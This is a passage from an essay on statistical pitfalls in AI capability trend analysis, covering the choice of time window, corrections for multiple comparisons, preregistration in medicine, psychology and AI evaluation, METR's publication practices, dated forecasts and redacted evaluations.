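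One remedy is to take the smallest p-value over all splits and compare it with a stricter threshold. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, that threshold has to be around 1% or lower. The calculation assumes a long series, linear methods that the researcher refits as data arrive, and stable relations between the variables.

Epoch AI also had to choose where to split its data. It began evaluating its curves in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. It chose these dates so that each curve had at least four or five points to start from, a reason that doesn't depend on the outcome. An outsider could still move each date by a few months and check whether the same curve performs best.

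*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) is about how much past data to use for each forecast. In exchange-rate research, the paper found studies of monthly data that used 93, 120 or 216 observations and studies of quarterly data that used 42, 45, 59 or 104. Most reported only one window size. Rossi and Inoue compute the test statistic for every size from 15% to 85% of the series and use either the largest value or the average, each with its own threshold.

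They point out that a single arbitrary window can also hide a real effect if the method works only in part of the series or needs to use less past data. When they searched over many window sizes, with thresholds adjusted for the search, they found stronger evidence that economic models can forecast exchange rates. An outsider who checks other windows may likewise find a stronger trend than the published one, since a cautious author may have picked a window that understates the change.

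Rossi and Inoue's method assumes that the series has no breaks if the forecasts are equally good, and that even the shortest window contains plenty of data. A window covering 15% of a 24-model series contains fewer than four models. The published thresholds are therefore a rough guide at best for most AI charts. A simulation using the chart's real dates and scatter is more reliable.

### What the simulation test can miss

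A corrected p-value of 20% does not show that progress was steady. If the invented developer's growth really had doubled for the last six models, their slope would exceed the long-run slope by about 0.87 points per model on average, close to the observed excess of 0.89. With a threshold of about 3 standard errors, the test would detect such a doubling only about 30% of the time. The claim is therefore not established, and settling it means waiting for more models.

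A change in trend is harder to detect with only ten models. Suppose the growth rate doubles halfway through, with the same scatter. If an analyst knew the date of the change in advance and compared the slopes of the two halves, they would find a significant difference no more than about a third of the time. If they had to search for the date, they would find one even less often. METR's January revision had 11 record-setting models, so finding nothing unusual in a series that short is weak evidence that nothing changed.

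The simulation also assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful when one developer builds several models on the same base or tunes them in the same way. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the standard error of a six-model window's slope is about 18% larger than the formula gives. The reported window's departure then shrinks from 2.46 to 2.09 standard errors, and its p-value before correction for the search rises from 1.4% to 3.7%.

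Horizon estimates for models from different developers can also share errors, because the models take the same test. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, and that tasks in a family tend to give similar results. If one family suits the models from a certain period, several horizons in a row will be too high.

Drawing blocks of neighbouring residuals, as White does, would allow for correlation between them, but 24 models make only eight blocks of three. Risbey and colleagues had decades of temperatures, so they could check their assumption that the noise was uncorrelated. They repeated their simulation with correlated noise and got nearly identical results. A dozen AI models are too few to estimate the correlation well, so it is better to run the test with several plausible values and report all the results.

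The list of eligible windows can matter even more. For the invented series, three defensible lists give these results:

| Windows the author could have reported | Corrected p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Only the latest six models | 1.4% |
| Four separate windows of six models | 5.5% |
| All 19 runs of six models | about 20% |

The first list suits an author who always reports on the latest six models and publishes on a fixed date. The second suits a report that appears after every sixth release, and the third suits someone who could have published at any time. A critic can choose a long list to dismiss a trend, just as a supporter can choose a short one to defend it.

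Specification curves have the same weakness. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over whether digital technology harms teenagers' well-being. One team ran a specification curve on three large datasets and found only a small association. Another team disagreed with some of the first team's choices, ran its own curve on the same data, and found a substantial association for social media use among girls. Simonsohn and colleagues expect such disagreements and argue that the curves at least show whether two sides disagree about which analyses are valid or merely reported different ones. For a window test, the practical answer is to publish the p-value for each plausible list, as in the table.

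### An unusual window is not proof of intent

Even a window fixed years in advance can turn out to be the most extreme in its grid. With 19 possible windows and a steady trend, this happens about one time in 19. If 20 of 200 authors searched for the most extreme window and the other 180 fixed theirs beforehand, a critic who accuses everyone whose window is the most extreme will catch all 20 but also accuse nine or ten of the others, so about a third of the accusations will be false.

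If the trend really has changed, the share of false accusations will be higher. An honest author who reports a recent speed-up will usually report the steepest window, because that is where the speed-up is. The simulation uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish this author from one who searched for a steep window. A low corrected p-value supports the claim of a change and a high one means the data don't establish it, but neither shows how the author chose the window.

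Authors who made their choices after seeing the data may still have acted in good faith. Rohrer and colleagues write that the garden of forking paths describes how people, themselves included, work when they have not registered their analysis in advance, and that it should not be read as an accusation of misconduct.

A critic can safely write that a reported speed-up disappears when the window starts one model earlier, because anyone can repeat the calculation. A claim about what the author knew or wanted needs a different kind of evidence, such as the memo in the Vioxx case.

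## Which commitments made in advance work?

An evaluator who fixes the analysis before any results exist cannot choose a time window to suit them. Such plans work best when outsiders can compare them with what the evaluator later did, and when someone has promised to publish the result whatever it is. In medicine and psychology, a lot of selection has persisted where those conditions were missing.

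### What to fix

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether time horizons will grow faster in 2027 than METR's long-run trend. A plan written in December 2026 could fix the following:

| Choice | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Main measure | Doubling time of the 50% time horizon |
| Time window | Models released from 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Baseline | 196 days, METR's doubling time since 2019 |
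| Models | Every main numbered release from three named companies, including those that set no record |
| Test version | One named version of the task suite, with one setup |
| Stopping rule | A single analysis on 31 January 2028 |

An evaluator who wants to check the results earlier must also list those checks in the plan, with the stricter thresholds that a sequential design requires. The list of models needs the most care, because nobody knows what companies will release. A plan to test "frontier models" is vague enough to let the evaluator drop a disappointing model later. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recommends criteria precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release qualifies.

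Writing the plan also lets an evaluator check whether it is worth carrying out. Suppose 12 models appear at even intervals and scatter around the trend by 0.75 doublings, as in the earlier invented example. The plan has roughly an 80% chance of detecting faster growth than the baseline if the true doubling time is 89 days, but only about a 20% chance if it is 131 days. An evaluator who works this out in 2026 can choose a longer window before seeing what result it gives.

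### The record in medicine and psychology

Trial registries keep a dated public record of what researchers planned to measure. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. The team compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so, and the team counted declared changes as correct.

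Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes in 58 trials, or 87%. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them. The 87% figure overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome out of a dozen was enough to count. But 13 trials failed to report at least one planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a review of 27 similar studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. One common discrepancy was a change in when researchers measured an outcome, which amounts to moving the end of the window.

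The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal* replied that it uses its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results. Registration made the discrepancies detectable, with one to seven hours of work per trial, but it gave nobody the power to get them corrected.

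A registered report is a stronger commitment. Before the researchers have any results, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper. In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of that gap may come from the choice of questions, since many of the registered reports were replications of earlier studies.

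Registering a plan seems to do less when no journal has promised to publish the study whatever its results. Vaccaro (2026) writes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. But van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones without a registered plan, and found that the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. A likely reason is that a plan alone doesn't stop researchers from leaving a failed study unpublished.

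### Plans for testing AI models

The model usually already exists when an AI evaluator writes a plan, and a private trial run costs almost nothing. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubted for this reason that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration matters most for cheap experiments, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

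Publishing the code would not reveal such a search, since the code reproduces only the version that the researcher kept. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried before registering, along with the exact model version, the full prompts and the rules for discarding answers. A dishonest researcher can still lie about the trial runs.

Thomas and colleagues register a plan for a model that nobody outside its developer can test yet, so the commitment doesn't depend on the researchers' honesty. They studied language models used to label research data, so their results don't directly concern capability trends. One task was to spot AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such texts were common. The other was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day was lower in about half the pairs. They ran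 11 setups on 20 models and counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day in at least 53% of the diaries.

In both tasks, about 73% of the setups that produced a false finding on one model did not do so on the next. Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on their own work. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of seven setups that had produced a false finding on the previous model, only one did so on Grok 4.20.

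Much of this may be lucky results failing to repeat. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. In the published results for the diary task, 24% of all valid scores crossed the threshold, compared with 27% of those that followed a false finding with the same setup, so a false finding on one model barely predicted one on the next. The method protects well against lucky results, but these data show less about how well it would work against a prompt that biases every model in the same direction.

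The wait for a new model averaged 14.5 days. A claim about a trend would take longer to test, because estimating a slope requires several new models.

Some AI researchers have also made their plans hard to alter. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, prompts and pass criteria in a version-control system before testing. Their software stopped if the provider returned a different model from the one in the plan. If they found a flaw in the plan after running experiments, they left the original file in place.

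*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of the software around a language model, registered its plan with an outside archive in November 2026 and recorded the plan's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The plan stayed under embargo until publication. An embargo would suit a developer that wants to commit to a test without telling its rivals, but the developer could register several secret plans and reveal only the convenient one unless outsiders can see how many there are.

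Even researchers who register a plan often deviate from it. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. The researchers also used pilot data they had planned to exclude and skipped a registered check against physicians' scores. The paper shows these deviations by listing the registered analyses next to the ones the researchers ran. *What Does a Harness Repair?* followed a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation reduces every claim to "descriptive only". One occurred, so the paper draws no conclusions about its hypotheses.

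*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, calls for reporting whether a public, dated plan, including how tasks would be selected or excluded, existed before the developers built the test. That would cover the choice of tasks, which plans for a single experiment usually treat as fixed.

### A promise to publish

METR makes a commitment close to that of a registered report. It publishes its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. Its staff adjust the setup on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test, so they can't tune it to the main test's tasks. METR also keeps a dated log of additions and corrections, and it names some recent models that have no estimate.

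The policy does not determine which models METR tests, or when, and METR doesn't promise comprehensive coverage. METR also sees each estimate before deciding whether it is reliable enough to publish, and readers don't learn how many it has held back. METR could fix most of this problem by announcing each test when it begins and later recording the outcome, even if the outcome is "no usable estimate". Readers could then distinguish models METR never tested from models whose results it didn't trust.

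### Forecasts with a date

A public forecast fixes the end of the window before anyone knows the result. If it also names the measure, changing the start date later cannot make a wrong forecast look right.

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI models would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days gives roughly 22, 45 and 120 hours. The median forecast was therefore close to the slowest trend, and Cotra gave little weight to the fastest.

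Cotra scored her own January forecast a month later in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) and judged it much too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. That verdict was early, and the January forecast may never get a final score on its original suite, because even its median lies above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. A forecast should therefore name a substitute measure in case the original one reaches its ceiling.

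Cotra gave a result above 40 hours a one-in-five chance, so such a result would not show that Cotra forecasts badly. Judging a forecaster requires looking at many forecasts and counting every one. Someone who remembers only the ones that came true is in the same position as the newsletter readers in White's example.

### When the test wears out

Rapid saturation is also the main objection to fixed plans. METR released its larger task suite at the end of January 2026, and its progress report for February already described the suite as nearly saturated. An evaluator who had promised to use only that suite all year would have learned little about the strongest models.

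The evaluator can instead plan for the replacement. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans with rules such as switching to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. The evaluator must choose both the threshold and the backup set beforehand. For time horizons, the rule could be to end the series when the first model passes 16 hours and start a new series on the next version of the suite.

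Joining the two series requires an overlap period in which the evaluator runs the same models, both old and new, on both versions. METR (2026) lists estimates on both its old and new suites for five models from 2025. All five estimates were higher on the new suite, by about 23% on average. An analyst with only these models might have multiplied every older horizon by 1.23 to make the series match. But the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions in the same comparison fell sharply, so the correction would have moved them in the wrong direction and hidden the steeper trend on the new suite.

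Developers also withdraw old models. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them, while METR was still using its old testing software. An evaluator who waits until the old test is useless may no longer be able to run the old models on the new one.

Other changes need a dated amendment that gives the reason and lists the results the evaluator had already seen. A correction made before any model has run on the new tasks deserves more trust than the same correction made after a surprising score. The evaluator should keep the original plan public and, where possible, report the result under both versions.

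### What can outsiders verify if the developer can redact?

Before METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, it secured the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that most of the key evidence is missing, and roughly what kind it is, but they can't recalculate the result.

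Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives evaluators access instead of publishing everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In late November a British parliamentary committee asked for METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would let more people check the evidence, though the public would still have to trust their findings.

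The terms of access can also affect which results are published. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could exit silently. If companies with bad results are more likely to do so, the published assessments will look too good as a group. METR also says that it contested relatively few redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and readers can allow for these terms because METR disclosed them.

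A more basic problem is that companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). If a company has never said which measure, baseline and models it will use, an auditor with full access can check its figures but can't tell whether it changed any of those choices.

A developer could commit to these choices publicly and still keep its data private. Before testing, it could publish its plan and the number of models it will test. When testing ends, it could publish a hash of the full results table. An auditor who later received the table could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. The auditor could not tell from the hash whether the developer had left out other tests, so they would also need the complete testing logs.
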